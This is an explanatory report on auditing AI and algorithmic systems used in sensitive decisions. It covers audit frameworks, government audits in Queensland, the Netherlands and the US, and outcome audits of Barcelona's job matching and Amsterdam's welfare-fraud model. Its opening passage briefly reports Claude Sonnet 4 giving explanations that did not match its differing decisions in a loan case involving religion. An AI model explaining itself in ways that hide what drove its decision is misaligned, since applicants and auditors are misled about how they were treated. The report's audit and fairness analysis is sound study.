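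They suggest a test of veracity that suits sensitive decisions. The assessor looks for two cases in which the system behaves differently but its explanations mention only facts that are the same in both. Claude Sonnet 4 failed in this way in the earlier loan example involving religion. An assistant can earn a tick for every kind of question and still fail this test, so the assessor should check veracity before counting ticks.

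The housing agency could also use the sheet to specify what it needs before buying an assistant. It should require the assistant to answer "how to be?", since the family would use that question to find out what would get them admitted, and to base its answers on the program's log.

### Reporting and following up

A useful report states what the auditors examined, the evidence for each finding, and who must fix each problem by when. The organisation should have a chance to reply. The Netherlands Court of Audit printed the Dutch government's reply and its own response, so readers can judge both. The responsible minister accepted the recommendations but objected that the Court had generalised from only three algorithms and paid less attention to good practice elsewhere. The Court answered that its framework covers risks that apply to all sorts of algorithms, and it promised to track the government's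 progress.

The process that Brand and colleagues propose ends when the auditors present their report to the organisation, which is too early for sensitive decisions. The auditors should return to repeat the failed tests and check whether the organisation has reopened the affected cases. Correcting an agency's letter template helps later applicants but not a family that has already acted on an incomplete letter.

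### What the main designs examine and miss

Mökander and colleagues describe ethics-based auditing as resting on three ideas: that orderly and transparent procedures improve governance, that early attention to design prevents harm, and that an independent auditor is more objective. In practice, it often focuses on how an organisation works and may involve no tests of the AI system.

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, mainly at Google and the non-profit Partnership on AI, published a method for a developer's own audit team. The team defines the product's intended use, maps the people involved, collects documents, tests the product, and then weighs the remaining risks. The team works inside the company and audits the product before release, which *Auditing AI*, a blog post by the telecoms company Orange, presents as the method's main advantage. But the company can keep the results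 private, and a test before release can't show what later happens to applicants.

In 2022 Luciano Floridi and colleagues published capAI to help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act. It covers a system from design to retirement. The company produces a detailed internal review and a short scorecard for outsiders, which is only as informative as that review.

The Dutch framework has five areas: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls such as access rights and back-ups, and ethics. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, auditors can filter the framework's spreadsheet for questions on a principle such as fairness. Brand and colleagues consider the framework very detailed, but they object that it doesn't address human rights in general and argue that bias should have its own area.

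Public bodies in Queensland, Australia, can assess the risks of their own AI systems using the state government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024), known as FAIRA. Staff describe a system's components, design, human involvement and likely effects, then identify risks and ways to reduce them. State policy requires a comprehensive risk assessment before an agency uses AI, as Crown Law's *Release of Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Policy* explains, but the agency doesn't have to use FAIRA. In August 2026 the government added a shorter version, *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE* (2026), for low-risk systems and trials.

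| Design | Who carries it out | What it examines best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based auditing | An independent auditor working with the organisation | Procedures and responsibilities | What the system does to people |
| Raji and colleagues' internal audit | The developer's own team | A product before release | Harm that appears in use |
| capAI | The company behind the system | Each stage of a system's life | Problems the company overlooks or leaves out |
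| Dutch framework | A national audit office | Controls on government algorithms | Wider effects on human rights |
| FAIRA | The agency using the system | Risks the agency can foresee | Actual decisions, and risks nobody there considers |
| Brand and colleagues' framework | A national audit office | Documents and legal compliance, with extra layers for language models | Whether affected people receive usable reasons |

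A self-assessment like FAIRA can make a later audit much easier by creating records for the auditor to check, but only if the agency carries it out. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the state's transport department had not yet done a dedicated ethical risk assessment for the two systems the audit examined.

### When principles conflict

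Principles can conflict. If the housing agency published exactly how it detects false applications, it would help honest applicants but also fraudsters. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes a general conflict between principles that favour openness and fairness and those that protect security and intellectual property. It also notes that existing frameworks differ in scope, measures and method, so a system that does well under one may do badly under another.

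A single principle, such as fairness, can support incompatible tests. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 100 people, which is 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. To approve half of each group, the lender would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and approve ten in the second who wouldn't. An auditor who counts errors would prefer the first policy, an auditor who compares approval rates, as the disparate impact ratio does, would prefer the second, and no general standard settles which of them is right.

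Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, argue that measurements should be used to start a discussion, inform design choices and make visible the values built into a system, rather than to decide whether it is "ethical". An organisation can set out the available trade-offs and justify its choice in public. This makes sense for a developer that is still improving a product, but it is less helpful to a family that has been refused and needs to know whether the agency treated it acceptably.

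*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* takes the opposite approach, proposing audits with public criteria and a definite result. This lets readers compare audits, but an organisation may start aiming for the measure and neglect its purpose. For example, an agency graded on the length of its letters could write longer ones without making them more informative.

For sensitive decisions, a combination of legal minimums and documented trade-offs seems best. Where the law sets a minimum, the auditor can treat it as a pass mark. A Norwegian agency, for instance, can't give up its duty to state reasons to get a more accurate model. Above that minimum, the agency should write down which trade-off it made, who approved it and whether affected people had a say. It should also set its thresholds before it sees the results, so it can't choose whichever measure makes the system look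 good.

### An audit at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with over 76,000 employees, published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020. A year later it hired an outside firm to check how well it followed them. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and looked closely at selected AI projects. Mökander and Floridi studied this ethics-based audit from the inside, observing the company for 12 months and interviewing 18 people.

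The first difficulty was scope. AstraZeneca's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would hide risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden routine work. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company set the scope with examples instead of a definition, excluding an ordinary statistical test but including an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial. This was practical, but it didn't produce a full inventory of systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose projects for close review.

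Suppliers were another problem. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee said the company had tried and failed to get it from an external partner. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict rules only to systems it builds itself, staff may outsource the riskiest work. They recommend adding ethical criteria to purchasing procedures.

AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles and another year to embed them. When the audit began, people in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document that explained how to apply them. The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year of one person's time, even though it was fairly light and included no technical tests of any AI model. One employee was surprised that the auditors asked only about assumptions and paperwork, and wondered what this had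 to do with AI.

The audit still had some benefits. The approaching deadline prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up procedures for following them. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, and learned more from the follow-up discussions than from any fixed list of questions. An auditor at the housing agency could similarly ask a caseworker to explain a real refusal, instead of asking whether the agency gives explanations.

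The study shows that a large company can carry out such an audit and that preparing for one can change what its managers pay attention to. The researchers didn't measure whether AstraZeneca's AI systems treated anyone better afterwards, and they acknowledge that an audit of procedures can't verify a system's effects over time. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and its staff helped write a companion paper that covers two years, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024). The account is more believable because the researchers reported the missing data and the unaware staff, but an independent study would be stronger evidence.

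### Were the other frameworks tried out first?

The public auditors' frameworks were tested the most in practice. The Dutch auditors met with about thirty experts and tested their framework on three government algorithms, then revised it before publication. The five-country white paper drew partly on pilot audits, according to the page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's national audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof. The Norwegian auditors used their questions to examine four AI systems, including one for medical diagnosis.

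Other designs were tested much less extensively. Raji and colleagues illustrated theirs with fictional products, including a photo booth that detects smiles. Winikoff and colleagues applied their scoresheet to six systems, but nobody else had used it when they published it. Evidence that capAI or FAIRA was tried before publication is harder to find.

Brand and colleagues tested their framework using only public information about a system that supports Dutch decisions on short-stay visas, without contacting the ministry that runs it. They found a clear purpose and human oversight, but no information on bias tests, data quality or the results of impact assessments. They call these significant gaps, although the ministry may have done the work without publishing it. The test shows that auditors can use the framework's questions to spot missing information, but it doesn't show how well the framework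 works when an organisation has to answer them.

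## What have government auditors found in AI systems?

Public auditors in Australia, Europe and the United States have begun to examine the AI systems their governments use. Most of this work is governance auditing, which covers rules, records and responsibilities. The auditors often found that agencies had no full list of their AI systems and had assessed the risks late or not at all.

The Queensland Audit Office's September 2025 report is the most useful case because its auditors judged an AI assistant and an image-recognition system by the same principles.

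### What Queensland's auditors looked for

The first part of the audit examined Queensland's customer services department, which writes AI policy for the whole state government. Auditors asked whether its rules were clear and based on evidence, whether it knew how public bodies were using AI, and whether it helped them manage the risks.

The second part covered two systems at the Department of Transport and Main Roads. One finds drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. The other is QChat, an AI assistant the government built for its staff, who use it to summarise documents, draft messages and analyse policy. The transport department had to show that it had suitable oversight, used an ethical framework to evaluate transparency, accountability and risk, and updated its controls as the risks changed.

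The auditors interviewed officials, read policies and performance reports, analysed data on usage and accuracy, and consulted two experts. The Queensland Audit Office states that it assessed only how well the department managed the ethical risks, not whether either system was ethical, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the fines were correct.

### From 208 million checks to 114,000 fines

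An outside company owns and runs the traffic cameras. The AI discards photos that are unlikely to show an offence, and the company's staff check the rest. They send possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review each one before the office issues a fine. The percentages below are calculated from the Queensland Audit Office's published numbers for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
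|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Assessments reviewed by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Possible offences reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The AI can assess the same photo for both offences, so the first figure is not a count of drivers. The last figure includes fines that the office later withdrew.

The company's staff rejected about 95% of what the AI passed on. The AI's job is only to narrow the search, so the high rejection rate doesn't mean it failed, and the auditors regarded the large number of human reviews as a useful check while its accuracy improves. But if the state ever dropped the human checks to save money, it would accuse a large number of innocent drivers.

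The revenue office then issued about 23,000 fewer fines than the possible offences it reviewed, a difference of roughly one in six. This suggests that its reviewers don't simply approve every case, and it is better evidence of real human involvement than a policy requiring it. The figures don't show how often the reviewers fined someone wrongly.

The transport department has other controls. Software crops the photos to protect people's identities before the company's staff see them. Each week the department checks whether the AI's results match human assessments, and each quarter it reviews the company's performance against targets in the contract. An oversight board and several committees meet regularly and record their decisions. Drivers can contest a fine in court.

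The department had no dedicated ethical risk assessment, although its earlier privacy assessments had covered some of the same issues, including discrimination and accountability. The auditors accepted that both systems were older than the state's AI policy, which introduced the requirement in September 2024. But the policy had been in force for a year by the time they reported.

### QChat had safeguards but little oversight

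Between its launch in February 2024 and the end of June 2025, QChat recorded 383,000 conversations with 18,950 public servants. The transport department's staff accounted for 72,000 of those conversations and 3,020 of the users.

QChat runs on OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft's filters are meant to reduce harmful or biased output. The customer services department has added instructions that block risky requests and keep answers in line with government values. Each agency can also add its own instructions, for example to stop QChat from giving outdated answers about its structure, but the transport department had not added any.

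The department also had a dashboard that showed how much its staff used QChat and summarised the types of conversation, but didn't use it to look for problems. Only the customer services department received more detailed data on content safety, which was the data most likely to reveal misuse, and it had not shared this with the department responsible for the staff's behaviour.

A security assessment in August 2024 recommended an AI policy, staff training and a procedure for privacy breaches. A year later, the transport department had still not put all of these in place. It had offered a training course on generative AI, but few people took it. It had no policy, risk management process or oversight body for QChat.

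One risk the auditors listed was that staff might misuse QChat's output when making decisions. For instance, an official might ask it to summarise a driver's complaint and then reject the complaint without reading it. The auditors did not report that this had happened, but the department wasn't monitoring the activity that might have revealed it. The driver would have no way to find out.

The camera system was easier to control because it does one job, and every possible offence passes through the same series of human checks. QChat does whatever its user asks, so there is no set stage at which someone can check the result. The auditors concluded that built-in safeguards can't deal with risks that depend on what staff type and how they use the answer. An agency that adopts a general-purpose assistant therefore depends more on training and monitoring, both of which the transport department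 had neglected.

### A good policy that nobody was tracking

The auditors judged Queensland's AI policy well designed. The state was the first Australian jurisdiction to require public bodies to follow ISO 38507, an international standard on how organisations should govern their use of AI.

The customer services department had no plan for evaluating the policy and too little information to tell whether it was working. It regularly collected details of other departments' digital systems, but not of their AI. The transport department had no central list of its own AI systems. The guidance on FAIRA, the state's risk assessment form, didn't specify how often agencies should use the form or whether to use it for older systems, which the transport department needed to know. Some agencies also found the form too complex for low-risk systems.

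These gaps make the praise for the policy's design less reassuring. A year after the state introduced the policy, the department the auditors examined most closely had failed to meet one of the policy's main requirements for both systems.

### Seven recommendations

The auditors made four recommendations to the customer services department and two to the transport department. They also recommended that all public bodies carry out ethical risk assessments. The departments accepted all the recommendations.

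The transport department promised to assess both systems with FAIRA by 31 December 2025 and to have central oversight of all its AI by early 2027. It also said it would start monitoring QChat once it received the content safety data, although it could have begun with the dashboard it already had.

The customer services department agreed to share that data and to produce the shorter version of FAIRA, which appeared in August 2026. It also promised to make one of the two forms compulsory and to collect the results. If it does so, the state will have a central record of its AI systems and their risks.

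The transport department planned to track its progress through its own audit and risk committee. This is normal practice, but it means the public must rely on the Audit Office to report whether the department met its deadlines.

Even a complete list soon goes out of date. In later advice to executives, the Audit Office's Tony Guerrero warns that AI is also appearing in programs that agencies already own, sometimes without users knowing. Guerrero suggests that leaders actively look for these uses and have their controls tested regularly, by independent reviewers if necessary.

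### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed one algorithm from each of nine organisations against the basic requirements in the Court's framework. Three of the nine met all the requirements.

| User | What the algorithm does | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
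| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photos | The office couldn't verify the results, had not assessed the effects on data protection, and had no agreement on responsibilities |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement on responsibilities after outsourcing the work |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak general IT controls |
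| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps decide on housing benefit | Weak general IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for the state pension | Weak general IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

An applicant for housing benefit would need to know which kind of failure the auditors had found. The algorithm pays out automatically if an application clearly meets the conditions, and an official reviews the others. Weak access controls could let someone tamper with an applicant's data, but they aren't evidence that the algorithm treats anyone unfairly. The passport case is closer to unfair treatment, because a tool that misjudges some people's photos could discriminate against them. The auditors found that the office couldn't rule out such discrimination, but they didn't find that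 it had happened.

The Court selected algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of irresponsible use, so the result doesn't mean that only a third of all Dutch government algorithms would pass. It also warned that removing an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

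The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on the problems. The auditors had to repeat two earlier recommendations from the Netherlands Court of Audit (2021), one for written agreements on the use of algorithms and one for continuous monitoring.

### How many systems does a government have?

In October 2024 the same auditors published a count of AI systems in Dutch central government. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, 70 organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, including 167 experiments. Most organisations had three or fewer. The police had 23, and the employee insurance agency UWV had ten, including one that predicts who will have no income after their benefit ends.

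DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of their AI systems. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the official public register of algorithms. Ewout Irrgang, a member of the Court's board, said, "You can only control the risks when you know them" (NL Times, 2024).

The count relied on what the organisations reported, but it still gave a far better picture than the auditors had in 2021, when they found no central source of information on the government's algorithms.

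### The US tax agency

Auditors have reviewed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) repeatedly in the past two years. The agency's uses of AI include helping to choose which tax returns to examine and answering taxpayers' questions.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is the IRS's dedicated watchdog. In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), it told the IRS to speed up its new system for governing AI and restrict staff access to outside generative AI services. The IRS agreed but said it had to adopt AI cautiously to protect taxpayers' rights.

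*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the IRS's inventory of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The public could not see 65 of these because they were either too sensitive to disclose or exempt as research. The inventory also left out tools for criminal cases, and more than a quarter of its entries omitted the benefit the agency expected. GAO also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to develop and support new AI tools.

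TIGTA returned to the subject in a report dated 24 September 2026, titled *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* according to Targeted News Service. This time the inspectors compared the agency's practice with rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The strictest of these rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety.

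IRS managers and data scientists told the inspectors that they checked the quality of the data behind their models. But FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of the five cases had documents describing the tests. Managers accepted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made documentation a priority.

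Staff may still have tested a system when the records are missing, but an auditor has only their word for it. A new employee also can't repeat a test that nobody wrote down, which is a particular problem for an agency that has been losing skilled staff.

The IRS told the inspectors that it had since adopted standard procedures for checking data. It also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems it was already using. The agency had therefore used some of these systems on taxpayers before it finished assessing their possible effects. Its published policy calls for an independent review of every high-impact use.

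### Missing lists and late assessments

The US Department of Agriculture had similar problems. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorisation to operate, according to ExecutiveGov. The department also had no formal process for tracking its AI inventory, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, and it missed the April 2026 deadline for basic risk management of its most important systems. MeriTalk reports that the inspector general attributed the problems to the department putting AI use ahead of security and governance.

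The same explanation fits much of what happened in Queensland and at the IRS. Staff can start using an AI tool in a day, but an assessment takes longer and may delay a project that managers want. Once a system is running, nobody has a strong reason to assess it until an auditor asks. An agency can fairly argue at first that its system is older than the rule, but that defence becomes weaker every year.

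An agency without a complete list of its AI systems may not know that AI played a part in a decision, and then it can't explain that part to the people affected. Auditors also can't choose a fair sample of systems from an incomplete list.

Outsourcing caused problems in some cases, but it doesn't have to. A private company owns Queensland's camera system, but its contract set performance targets and the transport department checked the results every week. The Dutch identity office also relied on outsiders, but it had no agreement on who was responsible for what and couldn't check the results itself.

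### Good records can hide bad decisions

The audit of the nine Dutch algorithms shows that the quality of an agency's controls can differ widely from the quality of its decisions. An agency could fail the audit because of its access rights even if it paid every benefit correctly. It could also pass when its officials were misreading the cases that the algorithm sent them.

To find out whether Queensland's cameras led to wrongful fines, new reviewers would have to examine the photos from a random sample of fines. Withdrawn fines and successful court challenges would add evidence. Reviewing a sample of the photos the AI discarded would show how many offences it missed. The published figures don't show either kind of error, because they include only how many cases passed each stage, not how many should have.

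Auditors tested explainability even less directly. It is one of the eight national principles that Queensland's auditors used as a reference, but in practice they asked whether the transport department had used an ethical framework to evaluate transparency. A department could satisfy them with a completed form even if its staff couldn't explain any decisions. The data they analysed on QChat covered who used it and for what, not whether its answers were right.

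In 2024, Norway's national auditors examined four AI systems and asked whether affected people could understand each one. But an auditor can answer that question from documents alone, without asking any of those people or comparing an explanation with the decision it is meant to explain.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2021 that the government algorithms it examined were not black boxes, so a specialist could analyse how they worked. Accurate explanations were therefore possible, though the audit didn't show that citizens were getting them. A specialist is unlikely to be able to analyse a language model like the one behind QChat in the same way.

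Two other audits of the IRS show that public auditors can examine more than documentation. In 2025 TIGTA reviewed the models that help select tax returns for examination, and recommended that the IRS judge them by the results of completed examinations. If examiners keep finding nothing wrong with the returns a model selects, it is selecting the wrong taxpayers, even if it is well documented.

The other audit covered IRS chatbots for people who owe tax. Bramwell (2026) explains in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the agency's own performance data was too unreliable to show whether the chatbots worked well. The inspectors also reviewed what one chatbot told people. They found 29 responses that either gave too little information or showed gaps in what the chatbot could recognise, and 44 keywords and questions that also showed such gaps. According to Bramwell, managers began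 correcting these problems as soon as the inspectors reported them.

Queensland's auditors could have tested QChat in a similar way, by giving it a few dozen old complaints, asking for summaries, and counting how often it left out a fact that mattered to the outcome. The transport department would have learned more about the danger to a driver from such a test than it could from a completed risk form, though the test would not have shown how officials use the summaries.

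## What have audits of real decisions found?

An outcome audit compares the decisions that different groups of people received, which most of the government audits described so far did not do. The auditors need only the decisions and some facts about the people, so the method works equally well for an AI assistant, a scoring model or a list of fixed rules. Auditors and journalists have published detailed results for three systems, none of them an AI assistant: a job-matching service in Barcelona, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, and checks on student grants across the Netherlands.

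### From counts to a ratio

Suppose an employment agency uses software to help shortlist people for jobs. The auditors would take these steps:

1. List every stage at which someone can drop out, such as the search, the shortlist and the interview.
2. Count how many people from each group reach each stage and how many pass it.
3. Compare the groups' selection rates.
4. Test whether chance could easily produce a gap that large.
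5. Repeat the comparison within smaller groups, such as women over 45 or candidates for full-time jobs.

For the third step, auditors often use the disparate impact ratio (DIR):

$$\text{DIR} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group in question}}{\text{selection rate of the reference group}}$$

The reference group is usually the one with the highest rate. If the agency shortlists 30 of 200 women (15%) and 40 of 200 men (20%), the ratio for women is 0.15 divided by 0.20, or 0.75. Under American guidelines from 1978 on selecting employees, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. EU law has no equivalent number.

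With so few people, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five if the agency treated men and women alike. If the agency shortlisted 300 of 2,000 women and 400 of 2,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 10,000. Auditors therefore need both the ratio, to measure the size of the gap, and the test, to measure the strength of the evidence.

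The fifth step matters because totals can hide gaps. In this invented example, the agency shortlists men and women at the same overall rate:

| Jobs | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-paid | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Better-paid | 30 of 300 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.50 |
| All | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse for both kinds of job. This doesn't show in the total because most of the women are candidates for lower-paid jobs, where everyone has a better chance.

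When being selected is a burden, as in a fraud investigation, the warning sign is instead a ratio well above 1.

### Barcelona's job-matching service

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 of the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

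The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer makes the final choice.

Overall, men and women seemed to do about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job and candidate were less equal:

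| Candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women fell below the 0.80 benchmark for mid-salary jobs, for full-time jobs and in the oldest age group. Their ratio for the best-paid jobs was above the benchmark, but the gap was still statistically significant. The ratios for the four age groups, from youngest to oldest, were 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77. They show a clear drop in the oldest group but no steady decline, although Galdón-Clavell describes the gender gap as widening with age.

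Women's profiles also matched lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and it was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting. Fifteen sectors showed no significant change.

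The differences by education and origin were larger. Most of the more educated groups had shortlisting rates 40% to 42% below that of high school graduates, perhaps because employers wanted people for entry-level jobs. This affected women more, since they made up 58% to 62% of several of these groups. The shortlisting rate was 10.27% for Spanish candidates, 5.80% for those from other EU countries and 6.48% for those from outside the EU. Language skills or unrecognised foreign qualifications could explain some of that gap, but the records include neither.

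### Nobody over 55

The records contain no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this absence by comparing the records with official labour statistics. The disparate impact ratio can't detect it, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

Older people may not have registered, the agency's practices may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data before the audit. The first two explanations would mean a public service was failing a large group, while the third would be a fault in the records.

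The gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to about 1.3 points in 2022. Over the same period, the shortlisting rates for both men and women fell from about 18% to about 9%, possibly because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's position relative to men's also improved, for reasons the records don't show. The ratios in the table combine all five years, so they may overstate the gap at the end of the period.

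### Weak points in the Barcelona data

Neither the agency nor the auditors could see how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. The platform lets analysts filter by age and sex, but nobody records whether they do. The agency also doesn't record which keywords analysts choose, which profiles a search leaves out, or why a candidate was rejected. The audit therefore can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. The data also don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, so differences in these could explain part of any gap.

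Gender is missing from 24% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. If people who leave these questions blank fare differently from those who answer, the true gaps could be larger or smaller.

The result for non-binary candidates is based on only 285 records. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of them, or about ten, whereas the men's rate of 11.89% would have produced about 34. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap if the records are independent. But one person can appear in many records, so the 285 may represent far fewer people. Repeated appearances also make the significance tests throughout the audit look somewhat stronger than they are.

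Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. If 24% of 497,000 records lacked a gender, about 378,000 would have one, but the paper reports more than 240,000 each for men and women, or more than 480,000 in total. It also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the non-EU group to employers, which would be less than one person in a group of 242. The men's overall shortlisting rate is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands probably cover only some of the records.

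The finding of overall equality is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on who was hired and the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' final decisions. Galdón-Clavell argues that this system would have passed an audit of overall selection rates, like those New York City requires for hiring tools. That may be true, but Galdón-Clavell compares overall hiring with shortlisting in particular groups. An audit of overall shortlisting might have revealed a gap without any further breakdown.

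The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, which is reasonable given how much the gap changed in five years. Gemma Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that sells audits, which is a reason for others to check the analysis. An EU research project funded the work. The differences between men and women in mid-salary and full-time jobs are the best-supported findings because they rest on large numbers, but they don't establish what caused the unequal outcomes.

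### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tested its model for bias before using it, whereas Barcelona's auditors studied a service that had already run for years. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors. An investigator could then ask for the applicant's bank statements or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of the cases it did investigate.

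*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative news organisation Lighthouse Reports, draws on code and documents that the city provided. The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, much as Rudin recommends. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender and ethnicity. The city also consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports.

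In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The existing process, in which staff chose whom to investigate, had different biases. It was more likely to wrongly select women than men, and less likely to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

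The city then changed how much weight each past case had in training the model. It gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had warranted investigation and more weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. In the official Algorithm Register, the city listed its analysis of bias among the advantages of the new approach.

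From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was dropping the model.

The training data explain part of this failure. More than half of the past cases warranted investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people receiving welfare, so a model that learned from those cases would tend to flag too many people. The training data don't explain why the bias reversed, but chance may have contributed, since the pilot covered only three months of applications.

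Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run its tests, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the city had little reason to invent figures that showed its project failing.

Amsterdam stopped using its model after an audit showed that the model was unfair. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that the city had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

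### Why fairness measures disagree

Lighthouse Reports also compared the original Amsterdam model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants using four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share it flags among those who don't warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
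| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but unfair to Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

The measures disagree because the two groups differ in how many people investigators thought worth investigating. The percentages in the table imply that this was about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones. For any group, let $p$ be the share of people who warrant investigation, $t$ the share of those people whom the model flags, and $w$ the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of people flagged among those who don't warrant investigation is then

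$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{w}{1-w} \times t$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and $w$ but different $p$, the result must also differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 200 in the first and 100 in the second have made an error. In both groups, the model finds half of the errors, and half of its flags are wrong. It therefore wrongly flags 100 of the 800 people without errors in the first group (12.5%), but only 50 of the 900 in the second (5.6%).

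Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another, but that doesn't follow from the mathematics. A model that sometimes flags people wrongly can't make all three rates equal when $p$ differs, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation can do harm and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. The choice was defensible, but the correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

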